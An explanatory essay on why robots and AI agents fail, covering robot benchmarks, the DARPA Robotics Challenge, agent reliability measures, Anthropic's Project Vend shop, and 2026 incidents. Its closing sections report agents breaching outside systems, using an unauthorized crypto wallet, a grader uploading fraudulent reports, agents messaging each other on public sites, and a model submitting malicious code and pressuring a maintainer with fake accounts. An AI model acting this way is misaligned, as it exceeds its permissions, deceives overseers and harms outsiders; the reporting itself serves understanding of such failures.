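|---|---|---|---|---|
| A guide to the task, made from a demonstration | 25% | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| A search through earlier camera images | 29% | 4 | 1 | 2 |
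| A check and correction of where the robot stands | 40% | 0 | 11 | 4 |
| A correction of the gripper's position | 47% | 0 | 1 | 9 |

Most of the recoveries were where one would expect. Two to four runs that had succeeded failed after each change, so the gains are smaller than the recoveries. Only the third fix had an effect clearly larger than chance when added by itself. The four fixes together also had a clear effect, raising success from 18% to 49% in scenes that Wang and colleagues had not used during development.

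Handling failures rose from 43 to 47, even though one of the fixes targeted them. Twelve runs that used to fail during planning or navigation now got as far as handling and failed there, so the VLA had not necessarily become worse at handling. The control system's share of breakdowns in Carlson's robots rose for a similar reason.

The fixes were much less effective against handling failures, where the final system recovered nine of 43, than against planning and navigation failures, where it recovered 21 of 38. Many of the remaining problems involved putting an object in the wrong place, dropping it on the way or knocking something over, and moving the gripper a few centimeters won't help once the robot has knocked over a stack of bowls.

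Wang and colleagues also tested the system on a real two-armed robot, which had to move a storage box from a cabinet to a table and serve a meal. They chose the setting and collected 500 demonstrations of the first task and 300 of the second. In ten trials of each task, the fixes raised the total number of successes from five to 13. These results support the simulation findings, but 20 trials in a setting where the robot had practiced provide little evidence of how it would perform in an unfamiliar kitchen.

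### Does more data close the gap?

Figure's comparison is the best evidence that it does, because the two models differed only in whether they had learned from Index. The company also trained models on four amounts of Index data, each double the last, and the error in predicting the robot's next action fell smoothly as the data grew. Figure used the first three results to predict the fourth and was off by 0.54% of the whole range. If that pattern continues, more data should keep improving the predictions.

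Results from other developers support this view. The Toyota Research Institute compared a model trained on broad data with models trained on single tasks, in 1,800 real runs and 47,000 simulated ones. According to Epoch AI, the broad model did as well or better on nearly all tasks. Xiaomi's general robot model, trained on over 100,000 hours of robot data, completed 45% of the longer tasks in new scenes in the benchmark that Wang and colleagues used, almost as many as Wang and colleagues' own system completed with all four fixes. Other general models completed 2% to 14%, but they differ from Xiaomi's in more than the amount of data.

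However, Figure's smooth curve shows prediction error, not how often the robot finishes making a bed. A model's average error covers every moment of a task, including many when a slightly wrong movement does no harm. A few difficult moments, such as when the fingers close on the edge of a towel, may decide whether the trial succeeds. The average could improve steadily while performance at those moments barely changes, or the reverse.

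In the headline comparison, Index raised the success rate sixfold, from 9% to 56%, but only halved the failure rate, from 91% to 44%. Figure would have to halve the failure rate between five and six more times to reach 1%, and nobody has shown how much data each halving takes.

More data may not make up for harder conditions. Epoch AI cites a Google DeepMind robot that learned to lace shoes. It succeeded 70% of the time on an easy version of the task after 2,000 demonstrations, but 40% of the time on a messier version after 3,000.

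Companies may instead achieve high reliability by narrowing the operating domain. Suppose a policy succeeds in 99% of tidy, well-lit rooms and in 30% of all others. In an even mix of the two, it succeeds about 65% of the time. A company that accepts only customers with tidy, well-lit rooms can report 99% without improving the policy. This is a legitimate way to build a useful product, as long as customers know about the restriction.

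The commercial record fits this explanation well. The robots with the highest success rates pick items in a warehouse zone without people or fold one napkin after another. But the evidence doesn't show that narrowing a robot's job is enough to make it reliable. Xiaomi's robot had a narrow task in a controlled setting and still failed about one time in ten.

It also matters which part of the operating domain a company narrows. DYNA's robot folded laundry in an office lobby, a parking lot and an exhibition hall, so its reliability did not depend on a single room. Its commercial work was narrow mainly in what it folded. Narrowing the location was evidently not enough to make Figure's older model, Helix 02, reliable. Figure trained it on data from the place where it would be tested and gave it twice as much adaptation data as Helix 2.5, yet Helix 2.5 achieved the same success rate in homes it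 had never entered. The comparison involved different models, so it can't show how well Helix 2.5 would do with practice in one home.

So far, varied data seems to have made robots moderately successful in more places, while success rates above 99% have come from narrowing the work to simple, repetitive tasks, usually with somebody nearby to handle exceptions. More data may eventually make robots that reliable in unfamiliar places too, but prediction errors can't establish this. Figure already has four models that differ only in how much human behavior they learned from. Running all four in the same unfamiliar homes and counting the beds each one finished making would show how much doubling the data improves reliability.

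## Why tests before deployment miss field failures

Developers usually test a robot at length before they deploy it, and it still fails in ways the tests didn't reveal. The June 2015 finals of the DARPA Robotics Challenge are a useful example because the teams had practiced on replicas of the course and then competed on one they didn't control. On each of two days, a robot had an hour to drive a small vehicle, get out, open a door, turn a valve, cut into a wall with a drill, complete a surprise task, cross rough ground or debris, and climb stairs.

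Most of the evidence about causes comes from the teams. *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?* combines voluntary reports from many of them with observations that Atkeson, Babu and colleagues made from videos. These researchers belonged to Team WPI-CMU, which competed with an Atlas, a humanoid robot built by Boston Dynamics. Because reporting was voluntary, the reports are better evidence that a problem occurred than of how common it was.

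### What the rehearsals missed

Some of the differences between the replicas and the real course were tiny. KAIST, the Korean team that won, had trouble because the drill bit was slightly longer than the one it had practiced with. The Japanese team AIST-NEDO's robot misjudged the height of the ground by 4 centimeters and fell as it came off the rough terrain. Team WPI-CMU had to adjust several settings that had been stable throughout its tests, perhaps because the robot was running on a battery for the first time. Atkeson and colleagues had seen the same thing in an earlier DARPA project, where behaviors that worked perfectly in their laboratory became erratic on a supposedly identical setup at a DARPA site.

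Testing also missed software bugs. Three teams that used the Atlas (WPI-CMU, MIT and the research institute IHMC) had tested extensively in simulation and on real robots in replicas of the course, but all three still had bugs that caused falls or poor performance. IHMC had tried especially hard to follow good software practice, but an undetected bug helped cause its robot's fall on the stairs on the first day.

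Atkeson and colleagues doubt that more simulation would have made a substantial difference, because they think simulations leave out too much, such as friction that changes with leaking oil, dust and heat. They believe more time with the real robot on the replica would have helped their own team. Both are opinions, but the one about practice time fits how little of the course some teams had practiced.

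The riskiest parts of a job may get the least practice before deployment, because a failed test can wreck the robot. Team WPI-CMU's robot climbed the full staircase for the first time at the finals. In *NO FALLS, NO RESETS*, Atkeson, Babu and colleagues explain that their safety line was not tall enough for the stairs and that they didn't trust the robot to climb without one. DARPA's official rehearsal did not allow safety lines, so WPI-CMU and IHMC skipped most of the tasks there for fear that a fall would wreck their robots.

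The robots also kept breaking. Team WPI-CMU's Atlas had a mean time between failures of hours or, at most, days. The team had developed a two-handed way of using the drill that was more reliable than its one-handed methods when both forearms worked. The forearms rarely both worked, so the team hardly ever got to practice it, and on the second day the right forearm failed as the robot began to cut. IHMC used one hand and completed the drill task on both days.

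Communications were also worse than DARPA had promised. On the second day, Team WPI-CMU lost contact with its robot for at least six minutes in front of the stairs, where it was supposed to have a full connection, and the time counted against the team. CHIMP, a tracked robot from another Carnegie Mellon team, apparently lost contact while driving and crashed the car. Atkeson and colleagues think both teams could easily have programmed their robots to act alone when the connection failed, but the teams had prepared for the conditions in the rules.

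Operators on all of the top six teams made major errors that led to a fall, a long delay, a failed task or a reset, in which people physically rescue the robot. The reports suggest that rushing caused problems for the operators, although no robot seems to have moved too fast to keep its balance. CHIMP's operators tried to go as fast as possible, and their robot fell and had two very different runs. Team WPI-CMU deliberately went slowly, finished its first run about 30 seconds before the time limit and never fell. Comparing two teams with different robots can't establish that haste caused the errors, but these operators had practiced for months, so lack of training is not an obvious explanation.

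### Freezing before a fall

Team WPI-CMU also had a safeguard that didn't depend on predicting what would go wrong. Its software tracked a robot's capture point, which is the place on the ground where the robot would have to step to come to rest. If that point lies within the area its feet cover, the robot can stop without taking a step. The team added a correction for outside forces:

corrected capture point = x + v√(z/g) + Fz/(mg)

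Here x is the horizontal position of the robot's center of mass, v is its speed, z is its height above the ground, m is the robot's mass, g is the acceleration due to gravity, and F is the estimated sideways push. For a 150-kilogram robot with its center of mass one meter up, drifting backward at 10 centimeters per second moves the point back by about 3 centimeters, and a 75-newton push from a wall moves it back another 5. A monitor that tracked only the center of mass would usually detect the problem too late.

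While the robot worked with its arms, the software froze it if the point left a safe region between its feet. The freeze canceled the arm movements but kept the robot balancing, and an operator then worked out how to recover. When the forearm failed on the second day, it wedged the drill into the wall and pushed the robot backward. The freeze stopped the robot in time, and the operator moved it back to safety.

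According to Atkeson and colleagues, the system prevented two falls at the finals. Their team was the only one to try every task without a fall or a reset in either run, and it scored 14 of 16 points. IHMC had a similar system that beeped when the capture point was off by about 2 centimeters and stopped the arms at 4 centimeters. IHMC found that its robot walked faster and fell less often with the system, because the operators worried less.

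The same monitor had caught the robot when its head snagged on a door frame in rehearsal. A broken forearm and a door frame both push the robot over, so a team that monitors for that push doesn't need to have tested for either. But freezing works only where standing still is safe. Team WPI-CMU switched off fall detection while the robot climbed out of the car because it had no reliable way to recover there.

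### How a good test result can mislead

If a robot cuts a hole a hundred times without failing, using the same drill bit each time, the rule of three lets its developers be confident that its failure rate with that bit is below about 3%. Because they have tested only one bit, more repetitions would lower that limit but wouldn't show how often the robot would fail with a longer bit.

Test teams also usually repair the robot and tidy up between trials, so one trial's consequences don't affect the next. In the finals, by contrast, MIT's robot broke a forearm in a fall on the first day, had to skip the drill task, and performed worse on the second day because of the damage. A success rate averaged over separate trials would not include the fall's effect on the second day. It would also count a dropped drill the same as a fall that breaks the robot.

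Developers choose which cases to test, and this affects the results even when nobody is trying to make the robot look good. After months of work, the cases a team thinks of are mostly ones it has already fixed. The contest removed much of this choice, but teams could still pick between rough terrain and debris. The wheeled robots took the debris, while every two-legged robot that got that far took the rough terrain. Two robots with the same score could therefore have shown different abilities.

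The people in a test are also unusual. They are often the robot's own developers, they aren't in a hurry, and they keep strangers away for safety. Tests therefore miss much of what goes wrong with people in the field, such as operators who panic and children who kick the robot.

Running the same test more often doesn't solve any of these problems. Several benchmarks published in 2026 are attempts to change the tests instead.

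### A scene that changes halfway through

Many robustness tests alter the lighting or move the objects before the robot starts, and then change nothing else. In *LIBERO-MAX*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) changed the scene while a simulated robot arm was already reaching for something. They ran each of 8,000 cases twice with the same starting position and first movements, and in one of the two runs they changed one thing as the gripper came within about 18 centimeters of a chosen object. The change could be a moved target or container, a shifted camera, noisy camera images, a new obstacle, distracting objects, or a different lighting or look of the scene.

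All 14 learned policies tested did worse when the scene changed. Their success rates fell by 11.0 to 25.7 percentage points. Depending on the policy, 20.8% to 56.1% of the cases solved in the unchanged scene failed after the change. SmolVLA had the smallest drop in percentage points because it solved only 26.1% of the undisturbed cases, but it lost the largest share of its successes. Moving objects and disturbing the camera generally reduced success the most, while new lighting or a new visual theme had less effect.

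It would be easy to conclude that the surprise was what defeated the robots. Zhang and colleagues checked this for camera shifts by also moving the camera before the robot started:

| Policy | Camera not moved | Moved before the start | Moved during the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 68.2% | 1.3% | 12.4% |
| π0.5 | 79.5% | 51.3% | 55.3% |
| HiMem-WAM | 72.5% | 68.8% | 72.6% |

All three policies did better when the camera moved during the task than when it was moved before the start, probably because they had already made some progress with the familiar view. An ordinary test with a moved camera would therefore have exposed most of X-VLA's weakness. But it would have missed the failures in 84 of the 3,000 combinations of policy and case, where the robot succeeded with the camera fixed in either position and failed only when the camera moved partway through.

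Many of these policies plan several movements at a time, so they carry out a few outdated ones after the scene changes. Looking more often didn't solve this. The researchers varied how often four policies looked at the scene, and at every setting the success rate was at least 11 points lower when the scene changed. X-VLA did worse overall when it looked more often.

### Failures that repeat and failures that don't

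A success rate alone doesn't show whether a robot fails at random or always in the same places. In *ROBOVAST*, Pasch, Wiest and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two kinds of failure by running a simulated TurtleBot 4, a small wheeled robot, through 5,480 combinations of map, route, obstacles, sensor quality and software settings. They ran each combination 20 times, for a total of more than 100,000 runs and over 1,800 hours of simulated driving. This took a computing cluster about seven hours.

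One set of runs tested whether the robot kept a safe distance from obstacles, one whether it still knew its position when laser readings were noisy or missing, and one whether it stayed close to an efficient route:

| Test | Runs counted | Failed | Share of failures from combinations that failed every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe distance | 25,966 | 10,065 (39%) | 94% |
| Degraded sensor | 31,450 | 5,409 (17%) | 33% |
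| Efficient route | 32,323 | 609 (2%) | 35% |

If every combination in the safety test had failed at random 39% of the time, the chance of a given combination failing 20 times in a row would have been less than one in 100 million. Some combinations always failed, while only about 4% of the other runs did, so the 39% average doesn't describe either group.

This affects how a developer should spend a testing budget. One run is enough to expose a failure that happens every time in a given situation, so the best way to find more of these failures is to try more situations. Rarer failures require repeated runs in the same situation. If a failure occurs in one run out of 20, a single run would miss it 95% of the time, and even 20 runs would miss it more than a third of the time. The teams in the DARPA contest repeated their tests many times but tried few different situations.

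The failures clustered around corners, doorways and walls, and were rare in open areas and straight corridors. Similarly, the CoBots needed help far more often on one floor of a building than on another. Pasch and colleagues had included several maps because the navigation software's own system tests use only one.

Some of the failures that occurred every time may come from the scoring rule, which treats a box-shaped obstacle as a circle that reaches its corners. If the circle is drawn on the floor plan, a robot that passes 20 centimeters from the flat side of an 80-centimeter box counts as unsafe, although the researchers estimate that it needs only 5 centimeters to stop. The 39% therefore shouldn't be read as a collision rate.

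Pasch and colleagues also leave out startup failures, in which the robot crashed or quit before moving, because these don't concern navigation. A customer would certainly count them as failures. The runs in the table add up to about 90,000, while 20 runs of each of the 5,480 combinations would make 109,600. Startup failures presumably explain much of the difference. The researchers studied one robot and have not yet compared their results with real tests.

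### Testing inside a learned simulator

Building a simulation of every kitchen by hand takes a lot of work. A newer option is a world model, a neural network that takes the robot's actions and generates the camera images that should follow. Developers can then train or test a policy inside the generated video. They have mostly judged world models by whether policies that do well in them also do well elsewhere. In *WorldFailBench*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked whether the policies also fail in the same ways.

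One study ran the same policies in seven world models and in a reference setting, then compared the kinds of error, the stage of the task at which they occurred, and the scene changes that turned success into failure. The reference was mostly conventional simulation, with only 400 of its 6,900 runs on a real robot, the G1 humanoid, so the study mainly measures agreement between two kinds of simulator.

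The results for 20 simulated two-armed tasks were poor. The best world model's success rates for the five policies had an average correlation of 0.597 with those from the reference simulator, where 1 would be perfect agreement. For the stage at which the policies failed, the correlation was only 0.052. Rerunning the reference simulator gave correlations of 0.942 and 0.903, so chance variation between runs can't explain this alone.

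In one task, sorting blocks by size, a policy failed to grasp the small block in 66% of the reference runs and failed to place it in 16%. In one of the world models, those figures were 6% and 46%. An engineer who relied on that world model would have worked on placing the block, even though the robot usually couldn't pick it up.

The world models also tended to make policies look too robust. The researchers selected 60 pairs of similar scenes where a policy's success rate in the reference differed by at least 30 percentage points. In one pair, turning a bottle another 20 degrees cut the reference success rate from 100% to zero. Four of the seven world models showed an improvement, one showed no change, and two showed a drop of only 20 points. Across all 60 pairs, 95.2% of the world models' comparisons understated the change.

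That percentage needs careful interpretation because Zhang and colleagues chose pairs where the true change was large, so an inaccurate model was more likely to understate the change than to overstate it. The test also would not reveal whether a world model predicts large changes where there are none. But missing large, sudden drops is a serious flaw in a model, however well it predicts other changes, because developers most need to find those drops before deployment.

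### What a reset is worth

*Embodied First Exam* measures how much resets matter for general-purpose AI agents that control simulated robots. It has 1,156 tasks on 47 kinds of robot, and the main results come from 456 of the harder ones. In the standard version, an agent gets only the robot's sensor data and usually can't start again. In the "privileged" version, it can also read the exact position of every object and reset the simulation any number of times.

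GPT-6 Astra, the best of the eight agents tested, completed 34% of the 456 tasks in the standard version. On the 391 tasks that had both versions, it completed 30% in the standard version and 77% in the privileged one, where an agent can practice on the exact scene until it succeeds. A developer who reported only the 77% would leave out how the agent performs without that practice.

The researchers then tested the two advantages separately and together, including on some tasks where the simulation kept running while the agent was thinking. The success rate was 28% with neither advantage, 45% with exact positions, 53% with unlimited resets, and 68% with both. With resets, only 14% of the successes came on the first try, and 66% began from a saved point partway through a task.

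One task was to carry three sheets of plywood indoors. With resets available, Claude Opus 5.5 rehearsed each stage in a copy of the simulation, where a fall had no consequences, and completed the task. In the standard version, it picked up two sheets, drove backward and sideways without checking the camera, hit a curb and tipped the robot over.

Most standard tests also pause the environment while the agent computes its next action, but the real world keeps moving. On 54 tasks that had both a paused and a continuous version, GPT-6 Astra completed 23 with pauses and 17 without. Gemini 4 Argon dropped from 15 to 5. Most of the tasks involved moving objects, so the drop would probably be smaller for an agent folding towels.

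### Why no failure was put down to the environment

The study sorted 4,772 failures by cause and labeled none of them "task or environment." In field records, however, the environment caused a substantial share of the failure events on the deep-sea robot Sentry, and heat in the rubble of the World Trade Center seems to have softened a robot's track until it came off. Either the simulated tests removed the environment as a cause, or the people and programs that sorted the failures gave environmental failures a different label.

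The label applies only if the rules leave no possible way to complete the task, or if something happens that the agent cannot react to. Most of the problems at the DARPA contest would not meet that standard. A robot can cut a wall with a longer drill bit, and it can keep going without a connection if somebody has programmed it to. Under these labeling rules, the fall caused by a 4-centimeter error would be a perception failure. The curb in the plywood task, though, could reasonably count as an environmental cause in a scheme like the one used for Sentry.

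The labels are also rough. AI agents wrote them from videos and logs, without access to the exact state of the simulation. They could identify only a "control" problem in 47% of the failures and gave no cause for another 21%. They often couldn't tell whether the robot had misjudged an object's position or moved badly. They may also have missed some impossible tasks, since 392 of the 1,156 tasks have no known solution to check against.

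Before the count, the researchers excluded 500 failed attempts, including 161 in which the AI provider's content filter cut off the agent. That is sensible in a study of how agents handle robots, but if a filter stopped a deployed robot's controller in the middle of a task, that would be a failure with a cause outside the agent's control.

The test did remove other causes of failure. Every attempt at a task began from the same frozen scene, and the simulated robots didn't wear out or meet strangers, so even perfect labels could not have recorded those problems. But I think the figure is exactly zero mainly because of the labeling, since the simulated surroundings clearly did contribute to failures. In RoboVAST, which is also a simulation, the same robot failed at doorways and not in open rooms.

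Sorting the same failures again with the categories used for Sentry would show how much the labels matter. A paired test like LIBERO-MAX avoids having to assign blame, because it compares results with and without a change in the scene. MolmoAct2, the policy that did best there, failed in 2,645 cases when the scene changed, but it had solved 1,336 of those, or about half, when nothing changed. The change caused those 1,336 failures, even if a reviewer would call every one of them a control error. That share can't be applied to a shop or a kitchen, because LIBERO-MAX schedules a change in every case. To estimate it for a real robot, an operator would have to record how often something moves while the robot is reaching for it, including the times when the robot copes.

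## How software agents fail in deployment

Software agents have a much shorter failure record than field robots, and companies report it in different units. Hardly anyone reports the hours an agent ran between failures. Most available figures give the share of tasks completed, and a growing number of incident reports describe what went wrong in particular cases.

### Freelance projects and research tasks

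The Remote Labor Index measures how often agents complete real paid freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent scored 2.5% when *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced the benchmark. Thirteen months later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort. Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%.

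The success rate rose more than sixteenfold, while the failure rate fell from 97.5% to 58.7%. A client who gave projects like these to the best agent would still have to reject more than half the results. The score also doesn't show whether a rejected project needed ten minutes of corrections or had to be redone from scratch.

OpenAI measures its agents on its own researchers' work. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that in October the company's agents, working without help, finished 46% of the tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code for serving models.

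Researchers decide which tasks to hand over to the agents. The doubling since March therefore understates the agents' progress if researchers gave them harder work as they improved, and overstates it if researchers learned to hand over only what agents do well. In either case, more than half of these tasks failed or needed a person, and needing a person would count as an intervention for a robot.

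### Right once and right every time

An agent that can do a task may not do it every time. In *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), Kelly and colleagues at Google tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 86% when a question counted only if a model got it right across repeated tries and close variants.

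That drop is about what independent errors would produce, since a model with a 3% chance of error on each try would get five in a row right 86% of the time. The questions are also much shorter than an agent's usual work, so errors have few chances to accumulate. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured consistency on longer tasks. They ran 15 models five times on each task in two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files, and τ-bench simulates airline customer service. The researchers used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because an earlier study had found errors in the other 24.

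Their measure of outcome consistency is the average over all tasks of

(2p − 1)²

where p is the share of runs in which the agent completed a given task. Suppose one agent always completes 80% of the tasks and never completes the rest. Another completes every task in four runs out of five. Both have an accuracy of 80%, but the first has a consistency of 1 and the second of 0.36. A user can learn what to give the first agent, while every job given to the second is a gamble. The measure rewards predictable failure as much as predictable success, so an agent that never completed anything would also score 1.

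Consistency was low for all 15 models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a problem in more ways and so vary more from run to run. Their overall reliability score, which also covers robustness and how well a model's confidence predicts its success, improved only a little over 24 months of model releases, rising moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA.

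With only 26 tasks, τ-bench can't measure small changes precisely. The study's newest models date from mid-2026, so it leaves out GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. The finding that accuracy can rise much faster than consistency probably still matters to anyone choosing an agent, because most published scores measure only accuracy.

### Do agents have a half-life?

Longer tasks give an agent more chances to fail. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed that agents fail at a constant rate throughout a task, as in the simplest model of robot reliability. Ord measured a task's length by the time a person would need for it, because an agent may work much faster or slower.

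The data came from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), for which the research organization METR gave agents 170 tasks, mostly in software and research engineering, and recorded how long people took to do them. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in human time, at which it succeeds half the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the original data, had a 50% time horizon of 59 minutes.

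If Ord's rule holds, the 50% horizon is a half-life. The agent completes half of the 59-minute tasks, a quarter of those twice as long and an eighth of those three times as long. The horizon for any other success rate p follows from the same rule:

horizon at p = 50% horizon × ln(p) / ln(0.5)

For an 80% success rate, the rule gives about a third of the 50% horizon, or 19 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. METR estimated 15 minutes, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data. For a 99% success rate, the rule gives a seventieth of the 50% horizon, or 51 seconds.

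Ord suggested that success may fall in this way because a task is a chain of steps and one failed step ruins it, which would suggest that the agents rarely recovered from their mistakes. The people METR tested did better on long tasks. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half and more than 20% of the time on 12-hour tasks, where a constant failure rate would have left them below 1%. People may be better at correcting themselves, but Ord noted that pooling people of different ability could produce the same pattern.

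Hamilton (2026) tested the rule on METR's data with a Weibull curve, which has a parameter, k, for how the failure rate changes during a task. The rate is constant when k is 1 and falls as the task goes on when k is below 1. Hamilton found k below 1 for every model and concluded that agents get better during a task instead of accumulating errors. Hamilton's result led Ord to give up the constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, which put k at about 0.6 for most agents and 0.37 for people.

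For an agent with a 59-minute horizon, the two curves differ most where there is least data:

| | Constant rate (k = 1) | Falling rate (k = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Longest task with 80% success | 19 minutes | 9 minutes |
| Longest task with 99% success | 51 seconds | 3 seconds |
| Success on a four-hour task | 6% | 20% |

The curve METR uses fits the data slightly better than the Weibull and gives a 99% horizon about 20 times longer, so Ord considers the 99% horizon deeply uncertain. This uncertainty matters because many employers would want at least a 99% success rate before leaving an agent unsupervised.

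Hamilton's interpretation has another problem, which Ord had mentioned in a 2025 footnote. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of getting through each hour of an easy task and a 10% chance for a hard one, and half of all tasks are easy. It would complete 50% of one-hour tasks and 41% of two-hour tasks, whereas a constant failure rate shared by all tasks would predict 25% for the two-hour tasks. The agent seems to fail less often after the first hour because nearly all the two-hour tasks it completes are easy, but its failure rate never changes within any task.

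Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that if an agent's 80% horizon is less than a quarter of its 50% horizon, a curve like METR's is compatible with a failure rate that falls, stays constant or rises within each task. METR found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% ones, so measuring the curve more precisely won't show which of these patterns holds.

Repeated runs of the same task can help show whether tasks differ a lot in difficulty. If they do, an agent will tend to pass or fail all of its runs on a given task. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data in which 83% of the sets of repeated runs were unanimous, compared with about 60% predicted if runs were independent. Another reanalysis corrected for differences in difficulty and found that the failure rate rose over the course of a task, the opposite of Hamilton's conclusion.

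That correction itself assumes that the first steps of a long task are as hard as the same steps in a short one. Zhao tested this in four experiments with two open models, on a generated task in which every step could be checked. In all four, asking for twice as many steps made the models less accurate on the steps that both versions shared. A large part of the effect came from the longer lists in the instructions.

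The tasks were artificial and the models were not the strongest available. But if the result holds for real work, a long job is harder from the start, and an operator might do better to split it into short pieces, provided someone can combine them afterward. Ord's half-life remains a rough way to summarize an agent's results on one set of tasks, but it can't show when in a task the agent will fail.

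### A shop with an agent in charge

The benchmarks end after minutes or hours, and nobody tries to cheat the agent. In 2025 Anthropic and the AI company Andon Labs put an agent in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent, a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet that they called Claudius, could search the web, keep notes, set prices and chat with customers. Willison, in *Project Vend*, quotes its instructions to make a profit by stocking popular products and the warning that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

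The shop lost money, according to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025). Employees goaded Claudius into selling products, especially tungsten cubes, at a substantial loss. It often quoted a price without checking what the item cost. For a time it told customers to send payments to an account that did not exist. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that sold online for about $15, Claudius only said it would keep the request in mind.

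Some of the errors recurred even after Claudius acknowledged them. An employee pointed out that a discount for Anthropic staff made little sense when nearly all the customers worked there. Claudius agreed and announced an end to discount codes, but resumed them within days. Its notes evidently did not make the correction permanent.

The strangest episode began around the end of March, when Claudius claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer. Nothing in the shop had broken, and Anthropic could not fully explain what had triggered the episode. It ended after Claudius wrongly concluded that somebody had played an April Fool's joke.

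Anthropic thought the agent had come close to succeeding. Al-Sibai, who covered the trial for the news site Futurism, thought it showed how bad AI is at managing things in the real world. Both were judging a model that is now several generations old.

In the second phase, Anthropic used newer models and gave the agent better tools, including records of what each product had cost. It also made Claudius check prices and delivery times before answering a request, and added a second agent to manage it. The manager cut the number of discounts but still approved lenient treatment of customers far more often than it refused. At night the two agents sometimes drifted into long exchanges about "eternal transcendence".

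The shop was now making money, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*, but customers could still manipulate the agents, and legal problems remained. The agents were ready to agree on a fixed price for onions to be delivered later, until someone pointed out that US law bans trading onion futures. Claudius also offered an employee a security job at less than California's minimum wage.

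Since the models, tools and rules all changed together, the trial can't show how much each helped. Profit also measures the whole mission, as completed dives do for the deep-sea robot Sentry. A shop can still make money in a month when its agent makes many small mistakes, if people catch the expensive ones.

### OpenAI's published cases

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. It then set up a public page to list misbehavior by its agents. The page had 19 cases by mid-October, as Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. Most took place in May or June, and OpenAI learned of many only months later.

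The case with the largest political effect began in June, when OpenAI's models accessed Australian government websites without authorization during internal training and evaluation. The sites included a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. According to Gibson's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), OpenAI discovered this in August and informed the Australian authorities in September through a general email address. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) calls it the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

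Smalley and Greig (2026) report in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* that the agents did not access individuals' medical records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told reporters that the country's network had not been compromised more broadly, but called the breach "obviously unacceptable". In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologized for both the access and its handling of the response.

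Forlini describes several other cases in which the agent's written reasoning is available. One model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had first refused its request, even though its reasoning repeatedly included the question of whether this was ethical. On June 26, a model came across a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it and used it to pay for something its task required. Its reasoning included a question about whether it had permission, followed by the claim that the funds were "effectively abandoned". OpenAI discovered the incident in September.

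In the most recent case, from October 6, a model that OpenAI uses to grade other models tried to upload fraudulent reports about what it had found in an evaluation.

Outside researchers have found further activity on sites that nobody had asked to host a test of AI agents. Fortune (2026) reported in September that agents had made close to 30 edits to a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher, leaving links to help each other with tasks. Agents had also exchanged more than 100 messages on text-sharing sites, some about a task on cancer statistics in Iowa.

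Reports from OpenAI and Anthropic, which had similar incidents, attribute much of this to operational mistakes that gave agents internet access and to tasks that were too difficult or impossible, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*. These causes explain how the agents could reach outside systems and why an honest attempt would have failed, but not why the agents broke in instead of reporting that they were stuck.

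AI researcher Yoshua Bengio has suggested that agents learn to cheat during training. A scoring program rewards them for completing tasks, and if it fails to detect cheating, it rewards that too, so the agent cheats more often. The hospital case is consistent with this, because OpenAI's automated grader marked some of the responses correct and others incorrect. But inconsistent grading on one task doesn't show what the model had learned in earlier training.

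OpenAI says it has since blocked live internet access during training and evaluation, improved its grading and extended its monitoring. Blocking internet access would have prevented most of the harm to outsiders, whatever the cause, but it will not help a customer whose agent needs the internet to do its job.

### The UK test of July 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident with models from two companies. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI was testing how well agents could carry out cyberattacks. The agents had open internet access, and some safety filters were switched off. On July 28, AISI's security team detected unusual data transfers and found that agents had taken sustained action against real people and organizations.

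The AI Incident Database lists 19 unsanctioned actions that began on July 26. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of them. In the most serious episode, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. AISI contained the activity and identified no resulting harm.

AISI attributes the agents' behavior partly to two of its own mistakes. The testers had misconfigured the tasks so that they had no apparent solution, which pushed the agents toward more creative and transgressive attempts. Cyber Daily reports that the testers also had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people, because it had not been clear that a model trained to behave well needed that instruction.

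In October AISI published a follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, based on replays of the scenario. Telling Mythos 5 that the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the attack rate, and when asked separately, the model often answered that such an attack would be harmful. A mistaken belief that the person was part of the exercise, or that the attack was harmless, therefore does not explain the behavior well. Anthropic called the behavior "a severe form of dishonesty".

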